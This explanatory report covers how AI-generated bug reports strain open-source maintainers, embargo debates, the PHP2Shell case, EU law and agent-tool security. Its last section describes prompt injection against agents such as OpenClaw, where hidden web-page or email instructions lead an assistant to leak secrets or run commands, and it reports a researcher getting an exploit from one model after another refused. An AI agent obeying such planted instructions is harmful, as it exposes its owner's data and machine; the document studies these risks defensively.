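Liu and colleagues found that AI was involved in 3,000 reports, or 2.5%. In 2,508 of these, a person had run into a problem and used AI to investigate it or write it up. In another 396, AI had found the bug, and in the remaining 96 the maintainers only suspected AI. The share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. The true figures must be higher, because when reporters didn't mention using AI, their reports usually ended up in the comparison group.

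The total number of bug reports to these projects stayed fairly stable. Stenberg similarly says in his slides that curl saw a surge only in vulnerability reports, not in ordinary issues or proposed code changes.

#### Were the AI reports any good?

Maintainers confirmed 61% of the AI-involved reports they reached a decision on, compared with 51% of the others. But some projects are stricter than others, and AI-involved reports were concentrated in certain projects and in later months. When Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and quarter, AI-involved reports were about as likely to be confirmed as the rest.

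The reports also improved. Among those with a decision, the share judged valid rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. However, the share without a decision also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers were settling the easy cases and leaving the hard ones, the improvement would look bigger than it was.

This matters most for the bugs that AI discovered. Of those 396 reports, maintainers confirmed about 101, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The success rate is therefore about 26% of all the reports, or 68% of those the maintainers decided.

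AI-generated reports varied widely in quality. A company's AI system sent Browser-use, a project that lets AI control a web browser, ten findings that several AI agents had supposedly reviewed. One finding claimed that an attacker who controlled a certain web address could make the program fetch whatever they liked, but the address was fixed in the code, so no attacker could change it. In another report, someone told the OpenSSL encryption project that a check for missing keys was the wrong way round. They said that they were not an expert on the kind of processor involved and that Claude, Anthropic's model, had found the problem. The maintainer apologised for the bug and promised a fix and a test.

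Reports were more likely to be valid if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the problem, with an odds ratio of 2.25. If half of otherwise similar reports were valid, 69% of those with AI-assisted reproduction would be. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.16 to 4.38. Using AI to diagnose the problem had a weaker association with validity (1.42), and using it to write the report had almost none (1.05), even though AI-involved reports were more complete. These associations don't prove that asking AI for a reproduction makes a report better, because careful reporters may simply be more likely to reproduce a bug.

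AI-generated reproducers, the code or instructions that trigger a bug, also needed checking. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of the others. The difference is too big to put down to chance, but the 23.5% figure is imprecise because the researchers found only 34 explicitly AI-generated reproducers, of which maintainers rejected eight.

#### How much work did they cause?

Liu and colleagues counted the actions maintainers took in the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test or suggesting a fix. Reports without known AI involvement received an average of two such actions. Reports by people who had help from AI received 0.46 more actions than comparable reports, mostly because maintainers spent more effort on testing and reading code.

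Reports of bugs that AI had discovered got 0.93 fewer comments, but many maintainers seem to have ignored them rather than found them easy to handle. Fewer than a fifth got any reply from a maintainer within 90 days. Of the 160 closed in that time, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments. Ignoring a report is riskier for a project when it describes a vulnerability than when it describes an obscure bug.

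The count also records a one-line question and a day of debugging as one action each, so it can't measure how many hours AI reports take to handle.

Afroz and colleagues found more signs of strain in a study of 294 repositories with over two million issues and pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Compared with predictions based on the years before 2025, projects received more pull requests and accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the prediction. A mentor quoted in the study used to enjoy correcting beginners' mistakes but now felt this was "doing free work for robots". The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025, and a bad pull request is a different burden from a bad vulnerability report. But the result suggests that newcomers suffer when maintainers have too much to read.

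### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers, listed 11 remedies, and surveyed 229 people involved in open source about them. Projects tended to prefer defensive measures that took little effort. The researchers warn that these protect maintainers' time at first but can gradually close a project to the newcomers it will need later. The survey measured whether people accepted the remedies, not whether the remedies worked.

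curl received reports less often after it stopped paying for them, but within weeks they were arriving faster than ever. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who sent slop in the hope of a reward, but it did not reduce the workload for long. Others have since closed reporting channels too, and Google stopped taking reports about its own open-source products under its bounty programme on 1 October 2026, according to Liu and colleagues.

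**Disclosure of AI use.** Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to say when they have used AI and to understand the code they submit. The Linux kernel asks for a tag on AI-assisted contributions and a human who takes responsibility for them. It also directs duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports away from its private security list, which spares the people who read it. But disclosure is a poor way to sort vulnerability reports, because every recent report at curl involved AI, and AI-involved reports in the 101 projects were no less valid than others. Asking what the reporter used AI for and what they checked themselves would be more informative.

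Bans do little to stop people who send only one report. The 3,000 AI-involved reports in the study by Liu and colleagues came from 2,316 accounts, or about 1.3 each, so banning a sender after one bad report would have prevented few others. Reputation systems have a similar weakness. Stenberg suspected in early 2026 that curl would eventually need one, but most of its reports come from first-time reporters. A project that accepted reports only from people with a record would miss most of its real vulnerabilities, unless it could see how new reporters had behaved elsewhere.

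**Required reproducers** have better support. A maintainer can run a self-contained script and see whether anything happens, which would have exposed the invented gdb session quickly. The reproducer has to be runnable, because a pasted transcript is as easy to fake as the rest of the report. Liu et al. tested their own advice by rerunning every reproducer and having colleagues look for mistakes before sending projects 53 reports of bugs found by AI. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the rest. The result is impressive, but the bugs came from fuzzing, which tends to produce valid reports anyway, and there was no comparison group.

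A reproducer also can't show that a bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's scanner supplied reproducers with its 45 findings, but curl still classed most of them as ordinary bugs.

**Attached fixes.** FFmpeg's developers had wanted patches from Google, and a recent pilot by GitHub and its owner Microsoft comes close to what they asked for. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. An article in Chinese, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), explains the procedure:

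1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each, spending about two days on each project.
4. They reported the results privately to the maintainers.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said it normally took 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report. At that rate the 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours to read, and every thousand raw findings would have taken 500 to 1,000 hours. The companies had moved most of the checking from the maintainers to their own staff.

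This is the most promising remedy, but the pilot was small. All six projects already had money from a GitHub fund, nobody compared them with projects that received ordinary reports, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. The pilot also depended on seven skilled people. Patches straight from a model are less reliable. Some of those from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone on the team had to study the report and write the fix. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers used 17% of explicitly AI-generated fixes and 21% of other proposed fixes, and the gap was wider among fixes from the same quarter.

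**Maintainers' own AI tools.** By May 2026, AI scans had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The team also uses AI to review new code before accepting it, which catches bugs that someone would otherwise have reported. A project that runs its own scans can choose when to do the work. Stenberg, for example, spread the 45 findings over several days to reduce the impact on his colleagues.

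The tools improve the code, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce the number of reports from outside, and the number curl receives has kept rising. Maintainers of other projects have been slower to adopt them. In the 101 projects, maintainers used AI in 3.4% of their replies in 2026, and five projects accounted for almost two thirds of those replies.

**Taking a break.** curl also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Someone had warned the team that, as a CNA, it had to respond to certain critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the organisation supervising curl could assign identifiers in an emergency, and none was needed. Only one report reached him by private email, and he ignored it. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to work they enjoyed. Stenberg said the break was possibly the "best project decision in a long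 while".

It was good for the maintainers, but it did not reduce the problem. At the end of August, a few days before a release, they had to pause their assessments again. From 26 October they began sending reports of low and medium severity to the public issue tracker, hoping outsiders would share the work. Stenberg admits this won't reduce the work per report.

### Was it AI or the reward?

In 2025 it probably took both AI and bounties to draw so many invalid reports. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and someone's report has a 1% chance of being valid. The expected reward is $5. That isn't worth a day's work, so few people would bother without AI, but it may well be worth a few minutes with a language model. Without the reward, people would have much less reason to send the report, though they might still hope for credit.

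curl's experience can't separate the two causes neatly. Between the end of January and the end of March 2026, the project stopped paying, left HackerOne, returned to it, and began to receive reports from people with better tools. Any of these changes could have affected the amount of slop.

The high volume of reports can't have depended on curl's bounty, because it returned after the bounty ended. Better tools are the most likely reason for the rise in quality, since many other projects noticed it at about the same time and are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty. The bounty had also attracted some good reports along with the slop, because people were using AI to find real vulnerabilities in curl while it was still running. AISLE, which makes one of those tools, argues that mass adoption made the typical report worse and the best ones better. It has an interest in saying so, but curl's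 reports from December 2025 support the claim.

Ending a bounty leaves incentives other than money in place. People interviewed or quoted by Afroz and colleagues blamed contributors who wanted a busier GitHub profile to show employers, and a published CVE can serve the same purpose.

The present overload has a different cause. Most reports are now accurate, and a project would want them even if the reporter's motives were poor, but there aren't enough people to deal with them. Companies' incentives matter more to this shortage than reporters' do. During the July break, curl promised full service to its paying support customers. A company that relied on curl and worried about a month without security work could have bought a contract, but according to Stenberg, no new customers signed up.

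## Secrecy and deadlines when no company stands behind the project

Many open-source projects have no security address for private reports, or have one that nobody reads, and some lost their last maintainer years ago. In other projects, a maintainer agrees that the flaw is serious but has no time to fix it, so the finder keeps it secret while nobody works on a patch. This often happened at libxml2 before its maintainer gave up embargoes.

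### What a finder can try

GitHub's private reporting form keeps the discussion and the patch out of public view, but it works only if the project's maintainers have turned it on. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that an advisory has no field for an embargo or a publication date, so the finder and the maintainers have to agree on dates themselves. The finder can't publish the project's advisory alone, so if the maintainers never log in, the report stays private on GitHub. The guide suggests that volunteers at least send a short reply explaining that they work on the project in their spare time, and promise only what they can deliver.

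Even a responsive maintainer may have to wait for GitHub to issue a CVE identifier. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. He used to get an identifier in two or three days, but by August 2026 it took three to four weeks, according to a comment quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Craig-Wood now ships fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number.

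If nobody answers, the finder can go to the people who distribute the software. Linux distributions such as Debian build their own copies of thousands of projects and can patch those copies without the maintainer's help. Their security teams share a private mailing list, linux-distros, which limits secrecy to 14 days and requires the finder to publish afterwards, so it suits someone who already has a patch or is close to one. Reporting to the list does little for people who got the software elsewhere, such as from npm, or for companies that copied the code into their own products.

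CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, can look for a missing maintainer, contact companies that use the code and publish a warning. It can also decline a case, and it can't order anyone to write a fix. Its 45-day disclosure deadline still applies if the project doesn't respond. For an abandoned library, CERT/CC is probably most useful for reaching the companies that ship it, since they have engineers who could write a fix.

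A finder who can program may prefer to write the patch. If no maintainer is left to accept it, the licence allows anyone to publish a fork, a separate copy of the project with the fix included. Getting people to use the fork is difficult because installation tools keep fetching the old package by name, and every program that depends on that package has to switch. A package registry could transfer the name to the finder, but whoever controls a popular package can run code on its users' machines. In 2024, a contributor to the compression tool xz turned out to have put a backdoor in it after spending years gaining the maintainer's trust. A fork also needs maintenance, which the finder may not want to take on.

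The remaining option is to publish without a fix. Users can then remove the software, disconnect it from the internet or turn off the faulty feature, but attackers can read the notice too. When a project is truly abandoned, waiting longer will not produce a patch, so the case for publishing is strong. The finder can reduce the damage by explaining how to disable the feature and withholding any working exploit.

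### Valsorda's argument against special treatment

All these options except publication assume that secrecy helps users while somebody prepares a fix. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, questioned that assumption in June. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues as follows:

1. Maintainers owe nobody a response to ordinary feedback. They can treat a bug report or a proposed change as a present, and use it or ignore it.
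2. Vulnerability reports used to be an exception because researchers supplied two things that maintainers needed to protect users. One was insight into a flaw, and the other was confidentiality while the project fixed it. Maintainers owed them a prompt response and credit in return.
3. Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers and attackers can both run them. The insight is no longer scarce.
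4. Attackers can ask their own models about the code, so keeping a report secret no longer hides much from them.
5. Vulnerability reports may therefore no longer deserve special treatment. Maintainers should spend their time on triage, fast repairs and prevention.

Valsorda isn't comfortable with this conclusion. A few days before writing the essay, he had argued that curl's month without vulnerability reports went too far, but by the time he wrote it he could no longer think of a good argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

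The third premise was slightly premature, as Valsorda admitted in a footnote. In April, Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected companies and vetted researchers (Risky Bulletin, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Valsorda expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. By late September, Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials on a set of 100 hard tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for older models (quoted by Willison). GLM-5.3 belongs to a Chinese family of models whose earlier versions anyone could download. The gap on this test had therefore nearly closed, about when Valsorda expected.

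Different researchers also keep finding the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that duplicate reports from people using the same AI tools had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

The fourth premise is weaker because of a point in Valsorda's own essay. He says that the bottleneck is now working out which potential flaws are real, and that attackers probably have the same bottleneck. If so, publishing a confirmed report saves attackers that work by identifying one real flaw among many doubtful ones. Secrecy protects that information even if every attacker has a good model.

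It also matters how long the secret has to last. Suppose attackers rediscover a flaw at random, after *m* days on average. The chance that at least one finds it during an embargo of *d* days is:

Chance of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*)

The two waiting times in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Length of embargo | If rediscovery takes a year on average | If it takes 30 days on average |
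|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 21% |
| 14 days | 4% | 37% |
| 90 days | 22% | 95% |

If rediscovery has become that much faster, a 90-day embargo will usually fail, but a one-week embargo will usually hold. Valsorda's premises therefore support much shorter embargoes better than no embargoes. Even a failed embargo may limit the damage, since one attacker with a secret exploit can do less harm than thousands who have read about the flaw.

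Rediscovery is less regular than the formula assumes. When a better model appears, several teams may find the same flaw within days of each other, even if nobody found it in the previous ten years.

### When the fix gives the secret away

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, raised a different problem in August. An AI agent may need only a small hint to find an embargoed flaw, so the embargo can fail even if no one rediscovers the flaw from scratch.

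A developer publicly proposed a fix for cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets an attacker use a specially written file path to get files outside the folder the server is meant to share. Within about ten minutes after he posted the fix, somebody was probing his website for this kind of flaw, according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter. He then tried to write an exploit with his own agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced one in under a minute from a vague description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers to find new exploits.

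The probes are not very strong evidence, because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on web servers. Madhavapeddy's experiment with the agents is stronger evidence. It shows that a vague description can be enough to find a simple, familiar type of flaw, though he already knew that there was one to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wants projects to patch and release faster.

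People could spot security fixes before they had AI agents to help them, and the same weakness broke a Linux embargo in May. A researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, noticed that the repair for a flaw called Copy Fail was incomplete. He followed the usual practice for that part of the kernel by posting the new fix publicly without mentioning security and explaining its importance only to a private list. Brad Spengler, a security developer, linked to the code change on Twitter without comment. Another researcher recognised what it fixed, wrote a working exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026).

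A public fix can go unreleased for much longer if maintainers forget about it. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, a company that sells security software, searched for fixes that maintainers had added to a project's main code but not to the latest version people could install. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he put his results "in the thousands" but did not say how many he had confirmed. Many of the code changes included the name of the related security advisory, which would make them as easy for an attacker to find as they were for him. He blames manual release work, which small teams neglect because they are busy with features.

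Projects could try to make their fixes less revealing. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, points out that a small, tidy patch reveals the flaw very precisely. The company suggests rewriting the surrounding code beforehand, or removing what an attacker needs instead of correcting the one faulty line. This might work for a well-staffed project, but volunteers would have more code to write and review, and an AI model that can work out the flaw from a small patch may be able to do so from a large one too.

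Keeping fixes private until release also takes up maintainers' time. rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month in 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood was keeping a dozen fixes in separate private copies of the code. He would have to combine them at release, and they might conflict with each other. He considered adding them to the public code straight away to avoid this work.

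### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The best recent test of an embargo involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. No company owns PHP. A small group of volunteers handles its security together with developers paid by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that depends on sponsors and grants. This makes the project much better equipped than rclone, but it still struggles to keep up with reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October 2026 the team published 15 CVEs, closed another 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. He asked people not to chase an answer by opening a public issue, because that would reveal the bug.

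The emergency involved two related flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. In one, when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP left behind half-prepared data and later treated it as valid. In the other, an error left PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, someone without an account could use either flaw to run code on a web server.

A developer had noticed signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions to PHP. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

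On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, showed that an attacker could exploit the problem to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, found a way to attack it eight days later. These reports support Valsorda's premise that insight is no longer scarce, but they also complicate it, because PHP's developers already suspected the problem and had scanned the code with Mythos earlier in the year. The repair became the top priority only after the outside reports made the full danger clear.

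The PHP team and the finders kept the flaws quiet while they prepared a fix and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get it early. The plan held until two days before the release:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon recorded the first known attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers began to circulate online, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score |
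| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announced the coming release early and moved it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread after it was taken down |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time for the patched versions |

PHP had said in its announcement that it might release even sooner if details became public or attacks began, according to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026). The leaked identifiers contained no technical details, but the video revealed a few and helped people write exploits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, as EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports.

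Attackers started scanning for vulnerable servers soon after the release. By 26 October one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had seen 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. But there was no sign of mass exploitation, and one security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government, which was serious but still far short of the mass hacking people had feared.

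PHP2Shell does not fit well with the idea that a rumour is enough for attackers. They had the identifiers almost a day before the patch was due and then had the patch itself, yet reliable exploits were still not in general use five days later. These flaws depended on delicate timing and on how each server used memory, whereas a path traversal follows a familiar pattern. Hints probably help attackers most with flaws that are simple to exploit.

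### The best case for keeping embargoes

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that coordinated disclosure worked. PHP's embargo "largely held", and a patch was available when the public learned how serious the flaws were. If Calif had published its findings on 11 August, attackers could have studied them for 71 days before a patch existed. Instead they had at most a few days with some clues, except for whoever was behind the attempt on 17 October, who had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

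Whittaker also thinks the internet was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, which makes it difficult to say how much secrecy helped. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the embargo might have failed sooner, but it would also have mattered more, because attackers could have used a published report immediately.

Two days after PHP's October patches, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw, without an embargo, that could let attackers run code. PHP was only getting ready to release a fix on 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Users were therefore exposed to a publicly known flaw for almost four weeks.

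Embargoes seem worthwhile when somebody is using the time to prepare a fix and the fix can reach many users quickly. PHP had a list of large hosts to contact and paid developers who worked through weekends. A project with neither benefits much less from the same 71 days. When no one outside was pressing for a repair of the 2024 flaw, secrecy protected users from a public hint but also made it easier to leave the flaw unfixed.

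### Deadlines for people who owe nothing

The companies whose models find many of these flaws disagree about how long to wait before publishing them. Google gives developers its usual 90 days, even for flaws found by Big Sleep. If a fix arrives in time, Google normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. Anthropic's policy for flaws found by Claude also starts with 90 days, but normally allows 45 days after a patch. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets no fixed deadline by default, because the company did not want to pressure developers when AI was finding more and more flaws.

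PHP's repair would have met a 90-day deadline with 19 days to spare. A 45-day deadline would have expired on 25 September, almost four weeks before the repair was finished, even though several people were working on it full-time. Wiz reported its findings on 24 August and waited until 21 September for an acknowledgement, although people were working on the problem during those four weeks.

An unpaid maintainer who misses any of these deadlines hasn't broken a promise. A deadline doesn't give them more time to work on the project, and it may make them feel guilty or lead them to quit.

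OpenAI's open timetable is easier on a volunteer who is making slow progress. If the project is abandoned, however, users might never hear about the flaw under an open timetable, while a 90-day deadline means three months of silence followed by publication without a patch. It would be better for the finder to ask first whether anybody intends to write a fix. If somebody does, the two can agree on a date and extend it if the work is going well. If nobody does, the finder should tell the distributions and large users straight away, because they can act, and give them a short deadline. That deadline serves mainly to warn users when the flaw will become public.

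### What European law now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts legal duties on some of those users. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and divides the people behind them into three groups with very different duties.

**Manufacturers** are companies that put a product on the market under their own name, including products built from open-source parts. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty also covers products already on sale when it took effect. A company that sold firewalls in the EU and learned in October that attackers were breaking into them through a vulnerability in PHP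 would have had to report it.

Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and publish a contact address for vulnerability reports. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they will have to report it to the component's maintainer, share any fix they write, and deal with the flaw in their own product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

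**Open-source stewards** are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. From December 2027, they will need a written security policy and will have to cooperate with the authorities. They will also have to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software. Stewards can't be fined under the Act.

Unpaid individuals who publish code without making a business of it have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who contribute to somebody else's project. Accepting donations doesn't make a volunteer a manufacturer if they aren't trying to make a profit, but someone who sells a paid version of their software may well be a manufacturer.

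This division supports what Wellnhofer said about the companies that shipped libxml2. They will be legally responsible for dealing with flaws in their own products, whether or not a volunteer has time to help. But a company can meet this duty by removing or replacing the component, and it has to share a fix only if it writes one. It doesn't have to pay the maintainer or help review the patch. Companies may also send volunteers more reports, because they will have a legal duty to pass on what they find.

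Under the reporting duty, more people also learn about a flaw before there is a patch, because a manufacturer may have to warn the authorities within a day. But attackers are already using these flaws, so there is less to keep secret.

### Who pays for the fixes

Several groups of companies have promised to help with the repairs. Poireault counts at least five initiatives announced in about two months in 2026:

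- IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May.
- Chainguard, the software-security company, presented Athena in mid-June.
- The Fintech Open Source Foundation, which brings together financial companies, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance in June.
- The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June.
- The chipmaker NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July.

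In July, the US government added Gold Eagle, a programme meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. All these efforts respond to a shortage. Messages to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, said that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

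Whether volunteers benefit will depend on where the fixes go. Lightwell is meant to serve Red Hat's business customers, who need fixes for the versions they already run. A company can provide those by patching its own copy, but everyone else stays exposed unless the patch also reaches the original project and a maintainer has time to review it. If a project has been abandoned, a coalition would have to maintain it or pay someone else to.

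PHP is an example of how outside money can help a project that has an organisation to receive it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit that led a developer to the memory-limit problem in 2024. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation won a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. The PHP Foundation said it could not have had several people working full-time on the October repair without its funding. It was asking for donations at the time, but the claim is plausible given how long the work had stalled before.

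The Alpha-Omega grant funded one full-time security engineer for six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. Manufacturers that sell products containing PHP will normally have to support those products for at least five years.

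## When unsafe behaviour in an agent tool counts as a vulnerability

Once researchers had demonstrated PHP2Shell, it was clearly a vulnerability, because a web server should never run a visitor's code. It is harder to say what an agent tool should never do, because people install these programs to let a language model act on a computer. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant. According to its trust page, its agents can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule tasks and send messages through WhatsApp, Slack and other services. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), an early guide, called this kind of access "spicy" and warned users that no setup was perfectly secure.

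If a stranger can make a web server run commands, the server has a vulnerability that needs urgent attention. OpenClaw is designed to run commands, so its maintainers need to know who caused a command and whether that person had the right to. In most software, maintainers can find this out by reading the code, but in an agent tool the answer may depend on how a model interpreted a piece of text.

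The model receives its owner's request, the web page it is reading and the output of its tools as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read. Log4j also acted on text from strangers, but its maintainers could remove the feature responsible. Developers can't remove a model's ability to follow written instructions, because the owner depends on that ability. They can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can write the same markers. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in OpenClaw Academy's *5 Prompt Injection Attacks That Could Compromise Your AI Agent*, say that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes).

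Wide access makes unsafe behaviour in an agent tool more dangerous. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an assistant to research a topic and write social media posts about it. A web page with hidden instructions could make the assistant read the owner's secrets and publish them. The owner had good reasons to let it browse, read files and post, but the combination created the danger.

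Users may not realise how much they have allowed an agent to do. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns in its guidance on OpenClaw that users may not know which data the agent will use or disclose during a task. In one example, OpenClaw automatically sends messages, files and emails to the outside company that runs the model.

### Four kinds of failure

People report at least four different problems in agent tools as vulnerabilities.

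The easiest case to judge is a coding error that lets somebody cross a boundary the project has stated. For example, an OpenClaw owner can list the people allowed to give the agent instructions through a chat service. On one service, Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw compared this list with display names, which users can change, so a stranger could pass as Alice by changing their name to "alice". *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports 13 security advisories for this kind of mistake, on Telegram, Discord, iMessage and other services. On Telegram, the developers had intended to match people by username and had even written a test to make sure it worked, but this let people who weren't on the list use the agent. The fix reversed the test, which now checks that OpenClaw blocks messages matched only by username.

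An unsafe default is a dangerous setting that applies unless the user changes it. Before version 1.0.216, the coding agent OpenCode automatically started a small server on the user's machine without a password. Any other program on the machine, or a website the user visited, could use this server to run commands. OSV's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-22812, with a severity score of 8.8. Users now have to turn the server on themselves, and those who do are responsible for protecting it, according to a copy of OpenCode's security policy. It is reasonable to hold developers responsible for the defaults and users for what they turn on, as long as the warning is clear.

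Other defaults are still in dispute. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a new sandbox for running untrusted code in isolation, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register.

In a pure prompt injection, every part of the program may work as intended. The model processes a malicious email and outputs a command, and the program runs it because the model is allowed to run commands. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the software that checks the command receives an ordinary request, with nothing to show that an attacker prompted it. So there may be no faulty line of code to correct and no safe version to install.

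The last kind is a harmful action with no attacker. A model might misunderstand a request and delete the wrong folder, or send a private file to a colleague. The damage can be as bad as in an attack. A missing safeguard could still meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability if it lets the agent break a security policy. For instance, if an agent deletes files without the confirmation its developers promised, they have a flaw to fix. If they never promised one, a CVE record would describe little more than a bad decision by the model.

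### OpenCode's unannounced fix

A company called Anomaly develops OpenCode, which more than 218,000 people have starred on GitHub (roughly like bookmarking it). OpenCode can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving a model extra tools, such as access to a database, to connect to services called MCP servers. These servers can run on the user's own machine or on somebody else's.

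On 29 August 2026 the security firm Pillar Security privately reported that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's machine through OpenCode. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), when a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server sends OpenCode a web address to open in the browser. On Windows, OpenCode passed this address to a program that also runs commands, without first making it safe. A specially written address could run a command with the developer's access.

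The attack did not work on macOS or ordinary Linux systems. It also required the developer to have added the server to OpenCode's settings and then started to sign in. But a server that was safe when the developer added it could become dangerous later if somebody broke into it or took over its internet domain.

Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September, 30 days after the report. It described the code change as a refactor, which normally means reorganising code without changing what it does. Neither the description nor the release notes mentioned a security flaw, and Anomaly did not publish an advisory or request a CVE. According to Poireault (2026), *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Anomaly told Pillar about a month after the report that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". Pillar asked it to reconsider, but Anomaly did not change its position.

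Pillar published its findings on 19 October. For the three weeks before that, users had no particular reason to install the update, although an attacker could have learned about the flaw from the code change. Even after publication, scanners could not flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32.

#### Anomaly's side

Anomaly's position was predictable, because OpenCode's policy excludes the behaviour of MCP servers that users configure themselves. The policy also warns that OpenCode does not isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. Its permission prompts help users keep track of what the agent is doing, but they do not sandbox it. Anyone who needs isolation should run OpenCode inside a container or a virtual machine.

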